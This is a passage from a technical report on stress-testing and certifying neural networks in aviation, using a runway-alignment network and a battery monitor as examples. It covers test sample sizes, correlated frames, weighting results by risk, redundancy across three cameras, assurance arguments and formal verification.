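A limit per slice requires the network to do well enough in each condition separately, so good results in daylight cannot make up for bad ones at night. A limit on the drop restricts how much worse the network does in each slice than in normal conditions. On its own, it favours networks that are bad everywhere, since one that is 5 metres off in clear weather and 5.1 metres off in fog has hardly any drop. A limit on dangerous errors restricts how often the network makes an error large enough to cause harm.

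The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already limits the probability of dangerous errors by conventional automatic landing systems in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). For example, the probability of touching down with the outer landing gear more than 21 metres from the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway may be at most one in a million when all conditions vary as they do in service. The limit is one in 100,000 when one condition stays at its most adverse value while the others vary, with a separate rule for wind. The limit for the most adverse value is therefore ten times the limit for normal variation, however rare that value is.

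A team could work back from the 21 metres to a limit for the runway network, although the EASA figure applies to touchdown and steering on the ground may need extra analysis. Suppose the outer wheel is 6 metres from the middle of the aircraft, and gusts and an imperfect touchdown can already put the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline. That leaves 5 metres for the network's error. The full set of limits might look like this, with invented numbers:

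| Kind of limit | Limit for the runway network |
|---|---|
| Per slice | Root-mean-square error in the offset $d$ of at most 2 metres |
| Drop | At most 1.5 metres more error than in clear daylight |
| Dangerous errors | An error of more than 5 metres on fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings |
| Refusals | The system steers on at least 95% of landings inside its operational design domain (ODD) |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives a figure in metres.

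The test limits refusals because a system can avoid dangerous errors by doing nothing. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with a laser scanner and discard any detection whose uncertainty is too high. They limited the share of wrong detections among those kept, and in a new condition some settings met this limit only by discarding most of the correct detections too. Developers may also adjust a system with the test in mind, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account.

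### From an aircraft-level objective to a limit for the model

The limits above start from a distance on the runway, whereas *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a probability that the aircraft's safety assessment allows. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and a simple program decides from several images whether to confirm it.

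1. **Aircraft.** The safety assessment classes a malfunction of the warning as minor, because pilots also watch for signs themselves. A minor failure may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Component.** A fault tree, which is a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, gives missed signs a share of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Assuming two signs on an average four-hour flight, Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.
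3. **Time available.** The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the network must find the sign from at most 85 metres away. After reaction and braking, this leaves a little over a second for detection, in which the network processes 12 images.
4. **Confirmation rule.** The program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
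5. **Single image.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the chance of missing it altogether is

$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

For $p = 0.124$, $P$ is almost exactly the permitted $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Pai chooses $p = 0.1$ to leave a margin, which lowers $P$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The network must therefore find the sign in at least 90% of test images.

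6. **Test data.** To keep the measured rate close enough to the true one, Pai allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a 0.1% chance $\delta$ of exceeding it. The number of independent images needed is

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \approx 26{,}393$$

The method gives engineers a reason to require 90% instead of 80% or 99%. It also shows how much the result depends on the condition. If poor light doubles the miss rate per image from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of missing the sign rises about 78 times, to 0.4%. If good and poor light were equally common, a network that missed no images in good light and 20% in poor light would miss 10% on average. It would meet the image requirement but still miss signs about ten times as often as the aircraft-level objective allows. The 90% requirement should therefore apply to each slice separately.

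The assumption of independence causes more trouble. Suppose glare hides 1% of signs in all 12 of their images, and the network detects every other sign in every image. It then misses the sign in only 1% of images, far better than required, but it also misses 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. A team should therefore also test the requirement from step 2 directly, on whole approaches to a sign. This takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, by the formula derived below.

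Pai's example leaves out false alarms, assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera, and leaves robustness to future work. Pai proposes dividing the permitted error rate of 0.124 between failures caused by disturbances and all other failures. A stress tester could then test against the share set for disturbances.

### The runway network's errors by condition

Paul and colleagues report the loss for all five runway networks in each of the four conditions. The loss combines the mean squared errors of the offset and the heading angle.

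| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Morning | 4.74 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Overcast | 3.88 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 71.08 | 69.61 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All conditions | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The network trained on all conditions has a loss of 15.74 at night, about five times its average in the three daytime conditions. Its pooled loss over all 26,396 test images is about 6.4, which is not close to its loss in either day or night. If night images made up 5% of the test set instead of a quarter, perhaps because the airline rarely flies after dark, the pooled loss would be about 3.9, only slightly above the afternoon figure. If the limit on pooled loss were 5, the network would fail with the original test set and pass with the one containing fewer night images, even though it performed no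 better at night.

The network trained only on afternoon images has a loss of 3.27 in the afternoon and 68.90 at night, a 21-fold increase. On a mix with 5% night images, its pooled loss would be about 6.8, close to the 6.4 that the all-conditions network gets on the original mix, even though its loss at night is more than four times as high. With a limit of 5 per slice, both networks would fail, and the results would show that night was the reason.

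### Why average loss does not show danger

Even the loss for a single slice mixes metres with degrees. If the loss is a plain sum, a value of 15.74 could mean a root-mean-square offset error of about 4 metres with every heading correct, or a heading error of about 4 degrees with every offset correct. The team needs separate figures for the two outputs because offset and heading errors endanger the aircraft in different ways.

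Suppose all of the night loss comes from the offset. Very different patterns of error would produce the same average:

| Errors in the offset | Average squared error | Errors over 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Always about 4 metres | 15.7 | None |
| 20 metres on 3.7% of images, otherwise 1 metre | 15.7 | 3.7% |
| Normally distributed around zero | 15.7 | 21% |

If errors were normally distributed, the average daytime loss of 3.23 would mean that 0.5% of errors were over 5 metres, and therefore dangerous. The loss at night is five times as large, but dangerous errors would be almost 40 times as common. That would also break a rule like EASA's, which allows the worst condition to be at most ten times as dangerous as the average.

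Real errors are often not normally distributed. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, tested a network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to structural failure. On about a million test cases, its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution fitted to the data, and in some of them the network dangerously underestimated the risk of failure.

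Lacasa and colleagues recommend keeping the sign of each error, since overestimating a structural risk is usually safer than underestimating it. For the runway network, underestimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline may be worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the steering correct too little. Small errors can also add up over several seconds, which a count of dangerous errors per image would miss. The team therefore has to simulate or fly whole landings to find out how many lead to a dangerous position.

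### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose that each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the team needs enough tests that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

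For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is $-2.9957 / -0.0010005 = 2{,}994.2$, so the team needs 2,995 independent tests without a failure. For small $p$, the formula is approximately $3/p$, the rule used earlier for dust storms.

Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 tests, and allowing two raises it to about 6,290. The team must decide in advance how many failures to allow, because if it starts with 2,995 tests and adds more each time one fails, a bad network gets several chances to pass, and the real confidence is below 95%.

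A test that allows no failures also rejects many good networks. A network that fails once in 3,000 landings has a third of the permitted failure rate, but only a 37% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. It would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000 to have a 95% chance. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to the developers but costs more. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, notes that the number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

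Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, the usual target for catastrophic failures, would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli also concluded that such testing was infeasible for conventional software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With their target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure in a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They argue that adding redundant versions does not solve the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

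Simulation can be much faster. A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would finish 3 billion hours in about four months, and importance sampling can reduce the number of runs further. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs once in 10 million hours and always causes a failure, the real failure rate will be at least 100 times the target.

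Less ambitious targets also require a lot of testing. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a self-driving car would need about 844 million miles without a failure to show a rate half that of human drivers, with a safety factor of two. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

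EASA's limit of one in a million for automatic landing lies between these extremes. Applicants typically fly about 100 landings, which on their own could show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. They therefore estimate the probability with a simulation, which they check against the flights. This is reasonable for a conventional autopilot, whose response to wind follows known equations. It is harder to justify for a network that processes images, because engineers must also show that the simulated images are realistic and that the network behaves smoothly between the cases they ran.

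### Why video frames are not independent tests

The formula requires independent tests, but successive frames of a video show almost the same scene. If the network fails on one frame because of a patch of glare, it will probably fail on the next one too, so the team learns little more from a hundred frames of that glare than from one.

A common correction for $n$ frames, with $m$ frames from each landing, is

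$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same landing. With 3,000 frames from 100 landings and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about 194. With a correlation of 1, it is 100, the number of landings.

The correlation between frames varies greatly from one recording to another. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) measured how image quality changed from frame to frame in two videos. A single independent frame gave as much information as about 6 frames of one video, or about 47 frames of the slower-changing one. If failures behaved like image quality, 2,995 frames of the second video would be worth about 64 independent tests. With no failures, these would show only that the failure rate is below 4.6%.

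Resampling avoids the need to estimate the correlation. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict how a scene will develop, had 27,000 trials from 704 videos. The study repeatedly drew videos at random, keeping all the trials from each one together, and recalculated the results each time. The resulting confidence intervals were up to 2.12 times as wide as those that treated every trial as independent. An interval 2.12 times as wide corresponds to about 6,000 independent trials. Resampling needs some failures to work with, because if every trial succeeds, every resample will too. In that case, the cautious choice is to count landings.

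Counting frames instead of whole recordings can change the verdict on a model. Patel and Jung used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, to test whether a setting chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still met its error limit in another, such as rain. When they counted frames, they found that some settings exceeded the limit in rain or at long distances. When they counted whole recordings, no setting clearly exceeded a limit, but neither dataset was large enough to show that any setting met one.

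The runway test set has 26,396 images, which happens to be three more than Pai's example requires. But the simulator recorded one image per second along the runway. If each run lasted 30 seconds, the 6,652 night images would come from about 222 runs. Counting each run as one test, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate at night is below about 1.3%. All the runs also used the same runway, so they provide only one sample for judging whether the network works at other airports.

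### Testing many slices at once

Suppose that a team tests 20 independent slices and flags any slice whose result would occur less than 5% of the time if the network met the limit there. Even if the network meets the limit in every slice, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A team that retrains its network because of one flagged slice may therefore be correcting a fault that does not exist. The team can reduce this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of slices. A level of 0.25% for each slice lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 4.9%, but the test then misses more real faults. For a safety-critical system, it is usually better to keep the 5% level and retest every flagged slice on new data. A slice that meets the limit has only a 0.25% chance of being flagged twice.

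The problem is different when the team requires proof in each slice that the network is good enough, as in the 2,995-test calculation. If the network must pass in all 20 slices, one that is unacceptable in any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the team needs no correction for the number of slices. But if the team approves the system only for the slices in which it passed, a network that is unacceptable in all 20 has up to a 64% chance of being approved for at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 5,989 tests per slice instead of 2,995.

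There can also be too many slices to check. Lacasa and colleagues point out that the errors of a model with $n$ input variables can be grouped by about $2^n$ combinations of those variables, or about 67 million for their 26-input network. They suggest using expert advice, or measuring which inputs affect the predictions most, to choose among them. The team should list the slices that count towards the verdict before testing and treat any others as exploratory. A surprising result in an exploratory slice is a good reason to collect more data, since the data that suggested the problem cannot also confirm it.

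Small slices often give no clear answer, so Patel and Jung allow three outcomes: the data show that the limit is met, show that it is not, or leave the question open. If 2 of 100 independent landings in fog have dangerous errors, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A limit of 1% falls inside that interval, so the result is open. The team should record it as open and collect more landings, since calling it a pass would reward the team for collecting too little data.

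### Reading a curve of performance against severity

A plot of error against severity shows how a network approaches its limit, which a single pass or fail cannot. Suppose a team measures the root-mean-square offset error of two networks in fog, with an ODD limit of 200 metres and an error limit of 2 metres:

| Visibility | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 m | 0.5 m |
| 800 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
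| 400 m | 1.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 200 m | 1.8 m | 1.9 m |
| 150 m | 2.2 m | 9.0 m |

Both networks meet the error limit everywhere inside the ODD, and network B has the lower average error there. But B's error rises sharply at some visibility below 400 metres. If the airport reports a visibility of 200 metres and the real figure is 150, A will be slightly over the error limit and B will be off by 9 metres. Most teams should prefer A, or use B only with a stricter visibility limit. In its guidance on high-altitude landings, EASA similarly asks for a sensitivity analysis to ensure performance is safe near every limit.

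The team doesn't know how the error changes between the measured points. If it changed linearly, B's error would be 1.25 metres at 300 metres of visibility, but it may already have jumped at 390, so the team needs to test more visibility levels in between.

Each point also needs a confidence interval, and the team should compare its upper end with the limit. If the interval for A at 200 metres runs from 1.5 to 2.1 metres, the team has not yet shown that the network meets a limit of 2 metres. If two points have overlapping intervals, a small dip or rise between them may be due to chance. A large improvement at a higher severity is more suspicious and may mean that the severity levels are in the wrong order.

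The choice of measure can completely hide a decline. When Patel and Jung's detector moved from clear weather to rain, a common score for how well its uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones did not fall. But the share of wrong detections it accepted, counted in frames, rose above the limit. The team should therefore plot the quantity it has set a limit for, such as the share of landings with an error over 5 metres.

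### From test results to risk in use

A stress test includes bad conditions far more often than the system will meet them in service, so its overall failure rate does not measure the risk to passengers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates how the mix of test cases affects the score, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

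Wiesbrock concludes that test cases should occur in proportion to their frequency in use. For rare conditions, this would be very wasteful, since only one landing in 1,000 would have a visibility below 200 metres. A team can instead test each condition as often as it needs to and weight the results afterwards:

$$R = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of landings in condition $i$, $f_i$ is the failure rate in that condition, and $R$ is the failure rate in service. The next table combines the airport's visibility records from earlier with invented failure rates.

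| Visibility | Share of landings | Dangerous errors in the test | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 800 m | 99% | 0.001% | 0.0010% |
| 400 to 800 m | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| 200 to 400 m | 0.2% | 2% | 0.0040% |
| Under 200 m | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0200% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0257% |

If the team ran equal numbers of tests in each row, the overall failure rate would be about 5.5%. The weighted rate is about 1 in 3,900 landings, over 200 times lower. The thickest fog accounts for more than three quarters of the weighted rate, although it affects only one landing in 1,000.

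The weights are estimates too. If fog under 200 metres were three times as common as the records suggest, perhaps because many flights land at dawn, the total risk would be about 2.6 times as high. For an emergency backup, the weights must reflect the weather during emergencies, which may be worse than average.

The largest uncertainty may be in clear weather, the easiest condition. Showing that the failure rate there is no higher than 0.001% takes about 300,000 independent landings without a failure. If the team ran only 2,995, it could rule out only rates above 0.1%. Because clear weather accounts for 99% of landings, clear-weather failures could then contribute a risk almost four times the total in the table. A team that spends its whole budget on fog may therefore still not know the overall risk.

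Weighting can also make a dangerous condition look acceptable because few people encounter it. At an airport where 2% of landings take place in fog under 200 metres, the same network would make dangerous errors on about 0.4% of landings, 16 times the average in the table. EASA's guidance allows a higher probability of error on a particular runway than on average, and for most errors the higher figure is ten times the average one. This network would exceed even that limit, so the team would have to keep a separate limit for thick fog alongside the weighted total.

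## Acting on failures and using the results as assurance evidence

If the runway network's loss at night comes entirely from the offset, the network fails the 2-metre limit suggested above. The team could write a new requirement, add data and retrain, narrow the operational design domain (ODD), filter out bad images, add a check elsewhere in the aircraft, or withdraw the function. The best response depends mainly on the cause, so engineers should first replay the failure and rule out a fault in the test, such as a misplaced label or an image that no camera could produce.

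### New requirements and retraining

A new requirement gives later versions a fixed test to pass, but it does not improve the network. In response to the robustness failure described earlier, Paul and colleagues required the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations under foreseeable operating conditions, and recorded which hazard the requirement mitigates.

A team could meet this requirement and still have a network that fails, since the all-conditions network does badly at night despite its night training images. The team therefore also needs a requirement on the output, such as an offset error of at most 2 metres on a moonless night with working runway lights. An earlier report from the same project, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), gives a good example of a requirement that a tester can check directly. Its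 battery monitor must call for maintenance when the battery's state of health falls below 70%, with a tolerance of 1%.

Retraining makes sense if the network lacks examples. The team can check this by comparing the network's error on the night images used in training with its error on new night images. If the error is 1 metre on the training images and 4 metres on the new ones, the training set probably has too little variety. If it is about 4 metres on both, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help. The network may be too small, or the pre-processing may have removed details it needs. In the published results, the all-conditions network has a lower loss at night than the one trained only on night images (15.7 against 21.6), which suggests that the daytime images helped, but not nearly enough.

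Retraining also changes the weights the network uses in every other condition. A version that does better at night may do worse in fog, so the team has to repeat the whole stress test.

### Why retraining uses up the test

If the network fails on 20 of 100 night landings and the developers add those 20 to the training set, the retrained network could pass all 100 by learning those particular scenes, yet still fail on a fifth of new night landings. Keeping the images out of training weakens this effect but does not remove it, because developers who have studied the failures will choose changes that help with them. Paul and colleagues require that developers not know the qualification data, except where the data completely capture the foreseeable operating conditions and knowing them would do no harm. They do not expect such complete coverage when conditions vary continuously.

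The old landings are still worth running because a failure on them shows that the retraining did not work or has broken something, although a pass is now weak evidence that the network can handle night landings.

Fresh data solve only part of the problem, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose every version makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, which is just too often to be acceptable. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 new tests. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is therefore about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

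The team can keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 5% by allowing 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous allowance on each later attempt. The first attempt then requires 3,688 tests without a failure, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. Because each attempt needs about 693 more tests than the one before, it is worth diagnosing a failure thoroughly on development data before collecting a new final test set.

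### Narrowing the domain, filtering images or withdrawing the function

Narrowing the ODD to daylight is the quickest response and needs no new network, but the system then can't be used in any emergency at night. Narrowing the ODD works best when the aircraft can recognise the excluded condition without using the camera. A daylight limit is easy to enforce because a computer can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position. A fog limit is harder to enforce because the reported visibility may be out of date or come from the other end of the runway.

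An input filter stops unsuitable images before they reach the network. In the GE design, each network's filter rejects images unlike its training data, but that data includes night images, so a filter working as intended would let them through. The team would need a filter that recognises images on which the network does badly, whether or not they resemble the training data. Paul and colleagues aimed for this in the battery project by putting protections around each network so that no decision would depend on it when its inputs were likely to produce poor predictions. One of the two battery networks has only seven inputs, so engineers can at least set a range for each. They have no comparable way to describe an unsuitable image of 128 pixels, and the runway report lists this as an open question.

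Filtering also replaces a wrong output with a missing one. The hazard assessment for the runway system classifies both misleading steering data and the loss of data from all three cameras as catastrophic. If darkness makes all three filters reject their images, the aircraft has no camera-based steering data. A pilot warned in time may be able to take over, but a system without a human operator needs another way to steer.

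Withdrawing the function is the safest response if it is only a convenience for the crew, but withdrawing an emergency backup may lead to a crash. A system that fails on 2% of night landings would still save 98% of the night flights on which nobody else could land the aircraft, but it would also endanger healthy flights whenever it took over by mistake. If pilots could not override it, more than 49 mistaken activations for every real emergency would cause more accidents than the system prevented.

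### A check on disagreement between three cameras

Paul and colleagues added redundancy because a single network cannot detect its own error on a normal-looking image. It has no information beyond its training data to judge the answer with. Their design has three cameras, each with its own filter and network, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They describe this as a simple example and note that other solutions exist.

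The requirement does not define how far apart the results must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. Images in the public dataset are one second apart. If a cycle also took one second, an aircraft moving at 60 metres per second would travel 600 metres before the announcement. At ten cycles per second, it would travel 60 metres.

The word "consecutive" also matters, because a single cycle of agreement restarts the count. If the results disagree on a fraction $p$ of cycles, independently from one cycle to the next, the average wait for ten disagreements in a row is

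$$\frac{1-p^{10}}{(1-p)\,p^{10}}$$

cycles. For $p = 0.8$ this is about 42 cycles, and for $p = 0.5$ it is 2,046, by which time the landing is long over. A rule that needed only eight disagreements in ten cycles would have a 68% chance of announcing the failure within the first ten cycles at $p = 0.8$. The stricter rule produces fewer false announcements, so the team has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

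Requirements-based testing can check that the flight management system counts cycles of disagreement correctly, for instance that it announces a failure after ten cycles but not after nine. A stress test has to establish whether the results disagree when the networks are wrong.

### Whether darkness could mislead all three cameras alike

Redundancy works well when the channels fail for different reasons. If each of three channels makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, independently of the others, all three do so on one landing in a billion. If a tenth of each channel's errors are common-cause failures, in which a single cause affects all three channels, the rate rises to about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times as high.

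Darkness is an obvious candidate because it affects all three cameras at once. Pre-processing shifts each image to a fixed average brightness, which would turn an almost black image into an almost uniform grey one. When an image contains no useful information, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to output the average of the right answers for similar training images. If the training positions lie evenly on both sides of the centreline, that average is close to zero for both outputs. All three networks would then indicate that the aircraft is aligned with the runway, even as the wind pushed it towards the edge. Because their outputs agree, the flight management system would announce nothing.

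Nobody appears to have shown that this happens. Runway lights and camera noise would usually leave some pattern in the image, and the three networks might respond to it differently. The public dataset has only one camera position, so it cannot show how the errors of the three cameras are related. Paul and colleagues classify a misleading result from the combined cameras as catastrophic but do not analyse the case in which all three agree on a wrong answer. An applicant using the Overarching Properties would have to analyse that case, because in the definitions that Daw and Holloway reproduce, a safety assessment includes evaluating potential common modes, which are single causes that can defeat several channels.

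The next table shows how much the relation between the networks' errors matters. The assumptions are that each network's errors at night are normally distributed with a root-mean-square value of 4 metres, that the flight management system averages the three offsets, and that two results disagree when they differ by more than 3 metres.

| Correlation between the networks' errors | Averaged offset wrong by more than 5 m | Two given networks disagree |
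|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 21% | Never |

A single network would be wrong by more than 5 metres on 21% of images. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging their estimates removes most of these large errors, and frequent disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging hardly helps and the networks rarely disagree, so the aircraft loses both protections.

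A team can test for this with few resources. It can first feed a uniform grey image to all three networks and compare the outputs, then render the same night landings from all three camera positions, with different levels of moonlight and some or all of the runway lights out. The important result is the share of landings on which the three networks agree but are wrong by more than 5 metres. The team cannot calculate this share from a single camera's correct results, however many landings it records.

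If the share is too high, training the three networks on different data may remove some shared errors, but it cannot supply detail that the cameras fail to capture in the dark. A different kind of sensor, such as satellite navigation or a radio beam from the airport, is more likely to help. In the GE design, the flight management system already combines the camera results with other sensor data to produce steering commands, but the requirement to announce a failure is based only on comparing the cameras with each other.

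### The Overarching Properties argument

A team that has corrected or contained the failures must still persuade an authority that the system is acceptable. The two GE reports do this by arguing that the network has the three Overarching Properties. They apply the properties only to the network and its input filter, and use existing standards such as DO-178C for the remaining software and hardware where possible.

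Each argument consists of a claim, the reasoning behind it, and premises that need supporting evidence. The premises for Intent are that the requirements are verifiable and cover everything the stakeholders need, that the development data contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and that the design deals with off-nominal inputs (those unlike the training data). The 2023 report numbers the premises for Correctness B1 to B5 and those for Innocuity C1 and C2. The table shows where test results could support each premise.

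| Premise | What must be true | Requirements-based results | Stress results |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The developers trained the network on the intended data | None, only records | None |
| B2 | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | None | The list of conditions, severity levels and realism checks |
| B3, B4 | The network and its filter meet their requirements | The main evidence | Results for any adverse condition with a required limit |
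| B5 | They handle off-nominal inputs correctly | Tests with invalid or missing images | Tests just beyond the ODD |
| C1 | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition | None | Searches for unknown failures |
| C2 | Requirements mitigate every identified failure condition | Tests of the filter and the flight management system | Tests of the whole system in conditions where the network fails |

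Paul and colleagues propose requirements-based results for B3 and B4, robustness tests for B5, and expert reviews for B2, C1 and C2. Adding stress results for B2, C1 and C2 would probably be valuable, because a reviewer of a safety assessment can easily overlook the same failure as its writers.

Fog and darkness are hard to classify in this structure. The 2023 report defines a network as robust if it tolerates minute changes to its input, and the network and filter together as robust if they respond correctly to abnormal inputs. A night image is not a minute change, nor is it an abnormal input for the all-conditions network. Poor performance at night therefore counts against Correctness only if a requirement sets a limit for it. Without such a requirement, a stress test can still reveal the problem as a missing failure condition under C1, which is another reason to turn stress failures into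 requirements.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the intended behaviour does not need. The reports therefore argue indirectly that no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact if the safety assessment has identified every failure condition and the system meets requirements that mitigate each one. The 2023 report describes this solution as ad hoc. The 2026 report extends C2 to include requirements on other components, because no requirement on a network can prevent every wrong answer.

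The argument depends on premises C1 and C2. Because both contain the word "every", one failure can refute either premise, but no number of successful tests can establish it. For example, a stress test that showed all three networks agreeing on a wrong position in the dark would refute C2. The safety assessment already lists misleading steering data as a failure condition, but the rule about disagreement would not mitigate it in this case.

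### The battery monitor and the runway system compared

The 2023 report applies the argument to a much simpler system. When an aircraft loses electrical power, a backup supply keeps the flight data recorder running for several minutes. Two small networks estimate the long-term health and current charge of the supply's battery, which reduces unnecessary charging and discharging for maintenance.

| | Battery monitor (2023) | Runway alignment (2026) |
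|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of a failure | Minor (level D) | Catastrophic (level A) |
| Network inputs | 7 for health, 25 for charge | 128 pixels |
| Data | Four batteries in a laboratory | One runway in a simulator |
| Protection outside the network component | Not part of the Innocuity premises | A requirement on the flight management system |
| Evidence | A method proposed for each applicable premise | Left to the engineers of each system |

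At level D, Paul and colleagues could treat the networks as black boxes and drop both B1 and the premise about malicious or incorrect development data. They reason that the development data correspond roughly to low-level requirements, which engineers need not verify at level D. This reasoning does not apply at level A, where a mislabelled or sabotaged training image could contribute to a fatal accident.

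Even the simple case has a serious gap in its data. The developers trained the health network on three batteries and tested it on the fourth. The laboratory stopped its experiments when a battery had lost about 30% of its capacity, a state of health of about 70%. The monitor must call for maintenance below 70%, so the data may contain very few examples of the values that should trigger that call. The obvious next step would be a stress test with older batteries, then one with very cold batteries.

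According to Daw and Holloway, the later work on the health network established Innocuity even though it could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 premises, under which Innocuity depends on the network meeting its requirements. The later argument presumably relied more on protection from outside the network.

Neither report completes an argument with evidence. The diagrams in the 2023 report mark goals for which the project produced no evidence. Paul and colleagues say that their approach does not prescribe a method, tool or procedure for showing that a premise holds, which leaves open what evidence to use and whether to include stress testing. Paul and colleagues also list questions they could not answer, such as how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to test whether data represent a complex set of conditions.

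*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) criticizes this openness, calling the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate and lets the properties apply to new technologies, and they cite a range of case studies. The battery case partly supports them, since the argument exposed a gap in the data. But two applicants could still offer very different amounts of evidence for the same premise, and an authority could not determine from the properties alone which amount is enough. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, identify many relevant kinds of evidence, including robustness to disturbed and unexpected inputs, but they also do not specify how much is sufficient for a given level of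 risk.

### What formal verification adds

Stress tests check only selected values, and formal verification can cover some of the gaps between them. Suppose one neuron calculates $\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then $2x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is always active and its output never exceeds 1.1. A verification program calculates such ranges layer by layer to obtain limits on the network's final output for every input in the given ranges.

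The difficulty comes from neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values. The program may have to consider each of these neurons as both active and inactive, so 100 of them can produce up to about $10^{30}$ combinations. Verification programs can rule out most combinations quickly, but computing time still tends to grow steeply with the size of the network. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

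Aerospace companies are helping to test these tools on realistic problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Collins Aerospace benchmark with three networks that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. The properties include robustness around a given input and monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in the expected direction when an input steadily rises or falls. Both apply only near chosen points, so engineers still have to choose points that represent the operating conditions.

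The region also has to resemble a real condition. A limit on the change in each pixel is easy to write as mathematics, but it includes patterns that fog could never produce and excludes thick fog. Uniform haze is an exception that suits verification well. If a fraction $t$ of the original contrast remains, each pixel becomes

$$x(t) = t\,J + (1-t)\,A$$

where $J$ is its clear brightness and $A$ the brightness of the haze. As $t$ changes, the whole image moves along a straight line. The output of a network like the runway one consists of straight segments along that line, so a program can find the ends of the segments and check every density between two severity levels. This could reveal a sudden jump in the error between 400 and 200 metres that tests at those two visibilities would miss. The proof would cover only that one image, and real fog, which depends on distance, would need a more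 complicated calculation.

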